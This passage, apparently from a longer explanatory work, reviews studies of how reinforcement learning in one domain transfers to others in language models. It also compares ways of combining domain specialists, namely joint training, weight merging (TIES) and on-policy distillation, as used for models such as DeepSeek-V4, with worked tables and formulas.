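Comparing identical copies of a model works for any number of domains. Engineers train each copy on one domain and then test every copy on all of them. The scores fill a table with one row for each kind of training and one column for each test. Here is an invented table for two of the hospital's jobs, with scores out of 100:

| Extra training | Mathematics test | Triage test |
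|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 56 |
| Triage | 35 | 70 |
| Laying out answers neatly | 40 | 56 |

Each copy gained 20 points in the subject it studied, which is ordinary learning. Triage training also lowered the mathematics score by 5 points, which is negative transfer. Layout training left the mathematics score at 40, so there was no transfer. After mathematics training, the triage score rose 6 points to 56, but the mathematics probably had nothing to do with it, because the copy that only practised layout gained the same 6 points. If the layout copy had stayed at 50, the rise would have been decent evidence of positive transfer from mathematics to triage.

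The bottom row serves the same purpose as the active control group in the chess experiments. Researchers who study transfer in models usually omit this control and compare each copy with the untrained model, so their positive results may overstate the transfer.

### Four domains and sixteen results

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, filled in a table like this for four domains. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about four billion weights. Each copy practised on 5,000 problems from one domain by reinforcement learning. In the logic problems, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. The puzzles were of 36 other kinds. The figures are changes in percentage points between the first training step and the last:

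| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training in any of the four domains raised the mathematics score, and logic problems raised it almost as much as mathematics problems did. Mathematics problems helped much less with logic, adding 9 points to the logic score, compared with nearly 77 from logic problems. On average, training in the other three domains added about 21 points in mathematics, 14 in science, 8 in logic and 3 in puzzles. Differences of a few points mean little, because the copies' mathematics scores already ranged from 36.4 to 41.8 at the first step, when they were still almost the same model.

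Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had already found much the same pattern in larger models. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, they trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion weights, using 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains. They improved at logic, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting a program's output without running it) mainly after training on the same kind of problem.

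Training in other domains also helped much more with the easier mathematics and programming tests than with AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, or with recent contest programming. It hardly helped on the tests where the models had done worst before this training. So the models gained most on problems they could nearly solve already.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues also tested published models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. On zebra puzzles, which give clues for working out things like who lives in which house, the 7-billion-weight mathematics models scored 1 out of 100 or less. A model of the same size trained on all six domains, with zebra puzzles among the logic problems, scored 39.

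### Learning how to give an answer

Some of the gains in these tables look doubtful. Yang's team measured science with GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, so guessing should score about 25 percent. Their copies started between 8 and 11 percent. A model that does much worse than guessing is probably failing to state its answer in a form the scoring program can read. Mathematics training raised the score to 19.6 percent, still worse than guessing, so the 9-point gain is hardly evidence that the model got better at science. Only the copies trained on science and on puzzles finished above 25 percent.

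*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and puzzles. The base model, which had only been pretrained, scored 0.27 percent on logic puzzles known as zebra puzzles, and 31.24 percent after training on code. But the "instruct" version, which had already learned to follow instructions, scored 31.50 percent with no extra training and only 32.14 percent after code training. The most likely explanation is that the base model could already solve some zebra puzzles, and code training taught it to present the solutions properly.

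The standard wording around a test question can change a model's score by about 70 percentage points, far more than most transfer effects in this field. Li and colleagues trained the instruct model on knights and knaves puzzles, then tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with different standard wordings around each question. The model got 73.2 percent right with the wording used in its training and 1.8 percent right with another common wording.

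Not all transfer comes from learning how to present answers, though. Cheng, Hao and colleagues were also concerned about this, so they trained every copy until its scores stopped rising, by which time it should have learned how to answer. They also found the same pattern in the 32-billion-weight model, which follows instructions better before any training. This makes their result harder to attribute to presentation than most others.

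### Does mathematics help puzzles and hurt code?

Li's team concluded that training a model in one domain can improve it in others. In the base model, mathematics training raised the average puzzle score by 13.4 points but lowered the average code score by 3.2. Puzzle training raised the mathematics score by 7.0 points and the code score by 3.9. Both main effects are less clear in the individual tests.

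The mathematics training came from two sources, ordinary competition problems and a game called CountDown, in which the player combines some given numbers to reach a target. These are the base model's scores on two tests that both ask for short programs:

| Trained on | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| Competition problems | 82.0 | 39.2 |
| CountDown | 23.8 | 35.4 |
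| Both | 66.5 | 62.0 |

"Mathematics hurts code" is a poor summary of this table. The model didn't simply become worse at programming, since it gained 12 points on one programming test and lost 26 on the other. The two sources also do much more damage separately than together, which suggests that training on only one kind of problem makes a model rigid about how it answers.

Mathematics training improved performance on puzzles, but not consistently. It raised the score on knights and knaves from 17.9 to 26.4 in the base model and from 10.1 to 26.9 in the instruct model. On zebra puzzles, it raised the base model's score, which had started near zero, but lowered the instruct model's from 31.5 to 24.6.

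Larger models don't necessarily transfer more of what they learn to other domains. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from half a billion to 72 billion weights, on mathematics. The models improved steadily at mathematics they hadn't seen, but their scores on code and science barely moved, and the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles.

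This seems to conflict with Cheng and Hao's finding that training in other domains readily improves performance in code and science, especially since Tan's team took its mathematics problems from the same collection. Part of the reason may be that Tan's team used the version with most of the easy problems removed. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared the two versions, 200 training steps on the harder problems produced a better mathematics score than 200 steps on the full range (21.7 against 15.8 on AIME) but a worse programming score (73.1 against 82.3 on HumanEval).

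### Practice and imitation

The method of training can matter as much as the subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were all good at mathematics. Some were better than their base models at other things and some were worse, and the best predictor of which was how they had been trained. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained to copy worked solutions word by word often lost them.

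Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan's team also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate solutions written by a larger model, with the wrong ones removed. Another wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
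|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies learned about the same amount of mathematics, but the one trained by imitation got much worse in other domains. One plausible reason is that a model learning from its own attempts stays close to the way it already writes, while one that imitates has to adopt another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found some support for this, in that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did. In mathematics, the words reinforcement learning affected most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation affected a wide range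 of words, many of them irrelevant to the task.

The paper also measures how far training shifted the model's internal activity, but this evidence is weaker. On tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was nearly the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) and imitation (38.2), although the model trained by imitation did far worse on those tests.

Imitation can do harm even within one area of mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by imitation to disprove false theorems with counterexamples. Every theorem in the training data was false, and the model learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample to whatever it was given. After training, the share of true theorems that it recognised as true fell from 27 percent to zero when the question came in the style used in training.

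Reinforcement learning then repaired the model's recognition of true theorems, although this training also used only false ones. Recognition rose to 65 percent when the model earned a reward only for contradicting the theorem's conclusion, but to only 34 percent when it could also earn partial credit for meeting the theorem's other conditions. Both versions became equally good at finding counterexamples, so skill at one task was a poor guide to skill at a closely related one, as with the market children's arithmetic.

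### The same lessons in two models

If transfer depended only on how subjects are related, training on the same mathematics problems should have similar effects on other subjects in any model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's team.

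| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

After training on mathematics, Qwen got better at planning and science and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the opposite. Whether mathematics training helps planning therefore depends on the model, and it may depend on other things too.

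The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemma had already been through post-training and Qwen hadn't. Gemma also gained only 2 points on MATH500, so it had little new skill to transfer. But its scores elsewhere often rose or fell by more than 2 points, so the model had changed in some way.

Mathematics training doesn't always have the same effect, even on the same model. Huan's team found that it made Qwen slightly better at following instructions (69.2 to 70.0). Cheng and Huang's team started from the same base model and took problems from the same source, but found that the model got worse (66.2 to 59.6). Its ability to spot false claims also rose in one study and fell in the other.

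The gain on the planning test depended heavily on the starting score. In Huan's study, the score rose sixfold, from 10.7 to 65.4, by far the largest relative gain outside mathematics. Cheng and Huang's team got almost the same final score, 66.1, but measured the untrained model at 54.3. The gain was 55 points in one study and 12 in the other, and almost all of that difference came from the untrained model's score. Huan's team summarised transfer with an index that averages relative gains, so a single low starting score like this one can dominate it.

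### The order of lessons

If domains affect one another, it should matter which comes first. Yang's team trained copies on two domains in turn, with all the training in one finished before the other began. (The scores in this part of the study run at different levels from their sixteen results above, so they are only comparable with one another.)

A copy of the model trained only on mathematics scored 82.8 percent in mathematics, and one trained only on science scored 38.3 percent in science. Training on mathematics and then science gave slightly better results than the specialist in each subject, with 83.3 percent in mathematics and 40.8 percent in science. Training on science and then mathematics gave worse results in both, with 77.8 percent in mathematics and 25.4 percent in science, which is about the level of random guessing.

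Forgetting is the obvious explanation for a lower science score, since the model was trained on science first and then for a long time on something else. It can't explain the mathematics score, which was 5 points lower even though mathematics came last. Training on science first must have made the model worse at learning mathematics. The same happened with logic, where a copy trained on logic alone scored 88.1 and a copy trained on science beforehand scored 80.5.

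With three domains the differences were larger. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average of 70 percent, while science, then mathematics, then logic gave 56. Logic reached only 63.8 in the second order, even though it came last. Yang and colleagues say they can't explain why. An unlucky run or two might account for some of it, but the average was higher when mathematics came first in all six comparisons that reversed mathematics and science.

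These results are some of the few that measure how earlier training affects later learning. Training on mathematics first helped a little with learning science, but most first subjects made no difference to the second or made it harder to learn. The results give little reason to hope that each new subject makes a model better at learning.

### Drawing out old knowledge or building a new skill

Transfer between domains has two main explanations. Training might draw out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining but rarely used, or it might build a new general skill, such as planning a solution or checking each step, that helps in every domain.

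The gains in the tables are mostly in familiar subjects, whereas a new general skill should help with unfamiliar ones too. Mathematics scores rise after almost any training, but puzzle scores rise after almost none except training on puzzles. Yang's team and Cheng and Hao's team both suggest that this is because the pretraining data for Qwen models included a great deal of mathematics and few logic puzzles. If training on knights and knaves puzzles had improved the model's reasoning in general, its scores on other puzzles should have risen by more than 3 points.

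Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite some odd results from other researchers that support the same conclusion. Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or given for answers known to be wrong. A model can't learn new mathematics from random rewards, so the training must be bringing out something it already had. Training with random rewards is also the closest match in this literature to the control row in the invented table. The effect is much weaker in other model families, which might be one reason Gemma and Qwen responded so differently.

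Still, these studies did not measure what text the models had already been trained on. The domains that improved little after training in other domains may simply be harder. Even within mathematics, scores improved less on harder tests.

#### Counting many attempts

Another way to separate the explanations is to let the model try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

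$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An untrained model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will seem unable to solve it on a normal test, but it has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should do better on the first attempt but lose its lead as both models get more attempts.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw roughly this on AIME 2024. Mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16 to 33 percent, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 90 percent of the problems and the trained one 83 percent. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the original model solved 27 and the trained one 25. I wouldn't draw a conclusion from a difference that small, but the trained model had clearly lost its large lead.

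The result was different on BoxNet, a reasoning task from outside the training data, where the same mathematics training raised success from 4 to 10 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. This is the best evidence here that training in one domain can extend what a model can do in another. It isn't conclusive, because the model might already have been able to solve more of the problems, but too rarely for 1,024 attempts to show it. If training raised the chance of success on each attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts would rise from about 10 percent to 64 percent without the model learning anything new.

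Zebra puzzles gave clearer evidence of new ability. After training on them, Cheng and Hao's models solved puzzles that the base models didn't solve however many attempts the researchers allowed. But this is evidence of a narrow new skill, since the models had trained on the same kind of puzzle.

#### A model of changing strategies

Cheng and Huang's team worked out how training could produce gains in one place and losses in another without creating anything. In their simplified mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let $\pi_0$ be the untrained model's probability of picking each strategy on some new problem, $S$ the strategies that training favoured most on similar problems, and $M$ the strategies that work on the new one. If training runs to its limit, the probability of picking a working strategy becomes

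$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the untrained model calculates directly half the time, checks cases one by one 30 percent of the time, and compares the problem with a familiar example 20 percent of the time. Training favours calculating and checking cases, so comparison disappears and the other two grow in proportion. The chance of picking the right strategy then rises from 30 to 37.5 percent on a new task where only checking cases works, but falls from 20 percent to zero on one where only comparison works. The same training therefore produces both positive and negative transfer, and its results would differ for a model that started with a different mix of strategies.

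This fits the mixed results well. But the mathematics assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that training never adds one. The team also had another language model sort Qwen's solutions by method, and the average number of methods per question fell from 3.2 before training to 2.7 after. About 13 percent of the trained model's solutions used a method that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those methods may be new, but others are probably just rare, since a method the untrained model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

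Overall, the evidence favours the view that training in one domain mostly draws out abilities the model already has, and builds some narrow skills when the model practises something unfamiliar. There is little sign of a new general skill. This counts against the AI companies' bet that training in thousands of environments will make models better at everything, though these experiments used six domains at most. It counts less against the idea of a general learner, because supporters can say that the general learning happened earlier, when the model learned mathematics, science and code from the same body of text through one simple procedure.

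### What would settle it

A better experiment would control the pretraining data. Engineers could pretrain two small models from scratch, one on text with plenty of mathematics and no logic puzzles, the other on text with plenty of logic puzzles and hardly any mathematics. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning in programming. If this training draws out abilities the models already have, the first model should improve mainly at mathematics and the second mainly at logic. If it builds a general skill, both should improve at both, and also at a newly invented game that is in neither model's pretraining data. Another copy of each model, trained with random rewards, would serve as the control. The engineers could also count how many examples each copy needs to learn the invented game, to test whether the training improved the ability to learn.

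Pretraining models from scratch would also help test the common idea that training on code improves a model's reasoning about other things. Studies of post-training can't test this, because the Qwen models had already been trained on a lot of code before the experiments began. A test needs two models whose pretraining differs only in the code, and that takes far more compute than a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

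The existing experiments are small in other ways. Most used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, nearly all of them Qwen, and several of the main runs lasted about 200 steps. Short runs may end before a model has developed new abilities. Both Cheng teams cite work by Liu and others in which much longer training produced solutions that the base model couldn't find, especially where it had started out weak.

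The domains are also more similar than their names suggest. Knights and knaves, zebra puzzles and competition mathematics all involve careful deduction from a few stated facts to a short answer that a program can check. Gaining 24 points in mathematics from logic training may be more like someone who sorts patients in a waiting room doing the same by telephone than like that person advising a quarrelling brother and sister. None of these tables includes a task similar to giving that advice.

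## Training domains together, or separately and then combining them

A company that wants one model to solve mathematics problems, write programs and follow instructions must decide whether to teach them in the same training run. Training in one domain can raise or lower performance in another, and it is hard to predict which. Several companies have recently trained a specialist model for each domain, then taught a single model to do what all the specialists can do. At first sight, this practice seems to support the idea that general intelligence needs separate competences.

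### How DeepSeek made V4

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) describes the procedure in its report on DeepSeek-V4. The larger version, V4-Pro, is a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek also calls its domain specialists "experts", but these are complete models rather than sub-networks of one model.

DeepSeek pretrained one model on 33 trillion tokens. It then trained a separate specialist from that model for each domain, including mathematics, coding, following instructions, and agent work (using software tools over many steps to finish a task). Each specialist began by imitating good examples from its domain.

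Each specialist then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried the same problem several times and training favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose one attempt in four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. For tasks with no easily checked answer, DeepSeek had the model grade attempts against written criteria, and trained it to grade better at the same time. The hospital could train a quarrel specialist this way, but somebody would still have to write the criteria.

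DeepSeek trained some of the specialists for different levels of effort rather than different subjects. It made separate ones for three ways of answering, from quick replies to very long reasoning, by changing how heavily it penalised length.

In the last step, more than ten specialists taught one student by on-policy distillation. At each point in the student's own answer, the loss measures how far its probabilities for the next token are from the specialist's. The measure is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

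$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_E(y)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the student's probability for token $y$ and $\pi_E(y)$ is the teacher's. It is "reverse" because the average uses the student's probabilities, not the teacher's. Suppose only two next words are possible, "multiply" and "add". The student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is

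$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31$$

Nearly all the trouble comes from "add", which the student finds four times as likely as the teacher does. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss drops to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two agree. DeepSeek's full objective adds up these losses over all the teachers:

$$L = \sum_i w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

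The number $w_i$ sets how much teacher $i$ counts. In practice, according to DeepSeek, the student learns from whichever specialist suits the task.

A version that needs less computation compares probabilities only for the word the student wrote. In the example, the estimate would be −0.41 when the student wrote "multiply" and +1.39 when it wrote "add". The average is still 0.31, but each individual estimate is far from it. DeepSeek attributes unstable training to this noise, so it compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

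The previous model, V3.2, had a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed domains. DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with distillation, saying that this avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed training or merging weights.

### Twelve teachers and seven

Two Korean companies have used much the same procedure. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve teachers, and Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes one with seven.

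| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Solar Open 2 | Motif 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 1.6 trillion | 250 billion | 314 billion |
| Shared training before the split | Pretraining | Pretraining, worked examples, joint reinforcement learning | Pretraining, worked examples |
| Teachers | More than ten | Twelve | Seven |
| How the teachers learned | Examples, then reinforcement learning | Examples, then reinforcement learning | Six by reinforcement learning, one by examples |
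| What a teacher supplies | Probabilities for every possible token | Probabilities for every possible token | Probability of the token the student wrote |

Upstage used both joint and separate training for Solar Open 2. It first trained the model jointly on a broad set of mostly scientific and mathematical tasks, then made specialists for separate domains because a specialist can reach peak performance in its own domain. But a specialist is "neither balanced nor deployable alone", and it is difficult to combine specialists without sacrificing peak performance in one domain for another.

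The simplest way to do that would be to have the student imitate the teachers' answers. Upstage rejected this because the student would never practise recovering from its own mistakes. If a student departs from what the teacher would write at one word in a hundred, fewer than 1 percent of its 500-word answers will match the teacher's to the end. Most of the time, it would be continuing from text unlike any it had seen in training. On-policy distillation has the student write its own answers and corrects those.

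Motif Technologies gives more practical reasons for separate runs. Its training tasks fall into 13 domains that are scored in different ways, and some take far longer to score than others. An attempt at a task in a computer terminal, for example, can run for an hour. Scores also vary much more in some domains than in others, and the company worried that mixing unrelated rewards would link otherwise separate failures. It grouped the 13 domains into six runs based on how similar their tasks and rewards were.

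Some of those rewards look hard to combine. Motif's teacher for long documents earns a third of a point for declining to answer a question, because "I don't know" is better than an invented answer. In the Korean part of the chat teacher's training, failing to answer earns nothing. The same reply could earn partial credit in one domain and nothing in the other, so a model trained on both at once would have to learn to distinguish the two kinds of question. It probably could, but if it didn't, engineers would find it harder to see what had gone wrong.

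### When the domains share a run

Joint training is still in use. *To Mix or To Merge* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as models that learned several domains at once by reinforcement learning, and GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as models that combined specialists. DeepSeek has made leading models using both methods.

Updates from different domains can conflict. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, which starts at 0. Its error in mathematics is $(w-3)^2$ and its error in quarrels is $(w+1)^2$, so the mathematics error is lowest at $w = 3$ and the quarrel error at $w = -1$. At the start, the mathematics error pushes $w$ up with a slope of size 6, and the quarrel error pushes it down with a slope of size 2. If half the training examples come from each domain, $w$ rises to 1 and stops there because the two slopes cancel, leaving both errors at 4.

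The share of training examples from each domain determines which domain loses most from this compromise. With three quarters of the examples from mathematics, $w$ settles at 2, which lowers the mathematics error to 1 and raises the quarrel error to 9. Engineers who train jointly therefore have to choose the proportions carefully.

Real models have billions of weights and can often avoid the compromise. If the small model has a second weight, $v$, that affects only quarrels, the quarrel error becomes $(w+v+1)^2$. Joint training can then reach $w=3$ and $v=-4$, where both errors are zero. The domains still pull $w$ in opposite directions at first, but $v$ can offset any change to $w$ that comes from training on mathematics.

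### Adding the specialists' weights

When models are trained separately and then merged, conflicts between them have to be handled after training. Suppose mathematics training changes two weights by (2, −1) and triage training changes the same two by (0, 3). Adding the changes gives (2, 2). The first weight has no conflict because only mathematics training changed it. The second does, because mathematics training lowered it by 1 but the merged model has it raised by 2. Averaging the changes instead gives (1, 1), which leaves the conflict in place and halves the change to the first weight.

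To resolve such clashes, a method called TIES drops each specialist's smallest changes, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. For the second weight, +3 is larger in size than −1, so TIES keeps the +3 and discards the −1, giving (2, 3). The merged model keeps all of the triage specialist's changes but loses one of the mathematics specialist's two, which may or may not affect its mathematics.

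Merging can also miss a solution that joint training would find. In the example with $w$ and $v$, training on mathematics alone gives (3, 0) and training on quarrels alone gives (−0.5, −0.5). Their sum is (2.5, −0.5), where the mathematics error is 0.25 but the quarrel error is 9. Joint training reduced both errors to zero because it could adjust $v$ while $w$ was moving.

One measure of how much two specialists conflict is the cosine between their weight changes, which is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the cosine between (2, −1) and (0, 3) is about −0.45. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, measured it for real specialists in five domains, at one middle layer of the network. The highest cosine was 0.05, between mathematics and science, and every pair involving instruction-following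 or tool use was within about 0.002 of zero.

These changes are close to perpendicular, so adding them does much less damage than in the two-weight example. A cosine near zero for the whole layer can still hide clashes on particular weights. If the changes agree in sign on half the shared weights and disagree on the other half, their contributions to the cosine roughly cancel, but the merged model still combines opposing changes on half of those weights.

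### The same lessons, taught three ways

Comparing V4 with a jointly trained model wouldn't show which method is better, because the two would also differ in size, data and much else. A fair comparison would train the same starting model both ways on the same data.

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base and gave it general training on 14 million examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model in mathematics, coding, science, instruction-following and tool use. They trained one copy on all five domains together for 1,000 steps. They also trained five specialists, each on one domain for 400 steps, and combined them in several ways. The specialist column below shows each specialist's results in its own domain.

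| Test | Before | Specialist | Joint | Distilled | TIES | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 64.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 50.1 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 54.8 | 40.8 |
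| Using tools (BFCL) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| Average of nine tests | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.0 | 53.7 |

Joint training, distillation and TIES scored within 0.6 points of one another on average. All three also scored slightly higher than the specialists did on their own subjects, so putting five subjects into one model did not lower performance overall. Plain averaging scored much lower, probably because it keeps only a fifth of each specialist's change to the weights. Gaps of a point or two in single rows are weak evidence of a real difference, since five of the nine tests allowed only one attempt per question.

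Joint training also took 58 percent of the computing time used for the five specialists and the distillation combined. When the researchers cut each specialist's training to 200 steps, so that the total matched the 1,000 steps of joint training, the merged model averaged 57.0, compared with 61.2 for the jointly trained model.

Training on mathematics alone barely changed the tool-use score, which went from 50.1 to 50.3. But merging the mathematics specialist into the tool-use specialist raised the latter's score from 59.1 to 61.5, and merging in the coding specialist raised it to 62.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with tools only once a model has learned how to call them. If so, testing a model in a domain it wasn't trained in will sometimes fail to detect useful skills, because the model lacks others that the task requires.

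Joint training, however, made the model much worse at judging its own reasoning. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning with the final answer removed, and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The model from before reinforcement learning averaged 83.3, the merged model 82.3 and the distilled model 81.0. The jointly trained model averaged 58.1, and only 27.5 on instruction-following. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between domains. It might also come from longer training, because the joint model trained for 1,000 steps and no specialist for more than 400. The drop did not show up in the ordinary test scores, so a hospital that relied on a model to check its own triage reasoning could miss the problem if it looked only at those scores.

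### Where the average hides a difference

Wu and colleagues compared merging, joint training and distillation on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. They used five similar domains, the same specialists for merging and distillation, and 32 attempts per question. These are the results for the larger model:

| Test | Before | Specialist | Merged | Joint | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
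| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 14.6 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 41.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 46.0 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 52.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 45.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.3 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Using tools (BFCL) | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 62.2 |
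| Average of eight tests | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| Total computing time (GPU-hours) | | 4,670 | 4,670 | 3,138 | 5,569 |

The averages are close again, but the methods have different strengths. The jointly trained model beat the mathematics specialist by 7 points on AIME 2026, although it was trained on only about two thirds as many mathematics problems. It hardly improved on IFEval, an instruction-following test. The distilled model scored close to its teachers on nearly every test. For the smaller model, merging gave the highest average of the three methods and joint training the lowest.

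Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the domains are related. Training in mathematics, science or code also improves the other two, so a joint model's science problems are, in effect, extra mathematics practice. Instruction-following gets no such benefit, so it improves only as fast as its own 19 percent share of the training allows.

Their explanation also fits the merged model, which they made by adding the five weight changes and multiplying the total by 0.6. If the changes are perpendicular, the merged model keeps 60 percent of each specialist's change, with no contribution from the other four. On IFBench, it kept about 60 percent of the instruction-following specialist's gain. In mathematics, it gained more than the specialist did, presumably because the science and code changes also helped.

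But Wang and colleagues found the opposite for instruction-following. Their joint model scored 61.2 on IFBench and their specialist 59.5, even though the joint model saw roughly half as many instruction-following prompts. Both teams mixed the domains in the same proportions, so the mixture can't explain the opposite results. However, Wang's team started from a base model and did its own general training, while Wu's team started from models that Qwen had already trained to follow instructions. We can't tell from either study whether these starting points explain the results, and it would be premature to conclude that joint training always weakens instruction-following.

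These results partly support DeepSeek. Distillation protected instruction-following in Wu's comparison, while joint training and merging both lost much of the specialist's gain. But it did not produce a better model on average, and it used the most compute because the company has to train every teacher before the student. Distillation itself took only 899 of the 5,569 GPU-hours, so a company that already has good specialists would need little extra compute.

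McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, also found a tie, but a much less informative one. He trained one Qwen3-8B specialist on easy tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated digital chores, and another on harder ones. Two models made by merging the specialists and one trained jointly on both kinds of task each succeeded on between 12 and 16 percent of 168 test tasks, compared with 6.6 percent before training. None of the differences among the trained models was statistically significant.

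With so few tasks, the margin of error on a success rate of 14 percent is about 5 points either way, so one method could be much better than another without the study detecting it. The single specialists tied with the combined models, which suggests there was little to gain from combining them. The specialists' tasks also differed in difficulty rather than subject. McClendon himself calls the result a bounded null, and it provides little evidence about combining subjects as different as mathematics and family advice.

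### What distillation can't teach

The distillation loss does not reward a student for doing better than its teacher. If the mathematics teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to the wrong word, training pushes the student towards 0.9 as well. Upstage chose to accept this limit and left out any reward for correct answers, because its teachers had already learned from such rewards and because the student could then write one answer per prompt instead of several.

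A distilled model can outperform its teacher, though. Wang's scored 4 points higher than its mathematics teacher on AIME 2025. A student with five teachers can apply what it learns from the coding teacher to mathematics problems, while the mathematics teacher was not trained that way. In Wu's study this happened less, and the distilled models scored slightly below their teachers on average.

Combining specialists also seems to add few new abilities. Wu and colleagues gave the 4-billion-weight models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem. All three combined models clearly beat their starting model on the first attempt, but the lead had disappeared by 32 attempts. Wu and colleagues point out that the teachers came from the same starting model as the student, so they had no new kinds of solution to pass on. Researchers found the same pattern when they counted many attempts after training in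 a single domain.

The balance between domains can go wrong in distillation as well as in joint training. Wu and colleagues sum the loss over every token the student produces, so a 5,000-token mathematics solution contributes a hundred times as many corrections as a 50-token reply to the quarrelling siblings. Engineers can compensate by adjusting the weights $w_i$ or the number of prompts once they notice the imbalance. Some unevenness remained in Wu's results. The 8-billion-weight student kept all of its teacher's gain on IFBench but only 57 percent of the gain in tool use.

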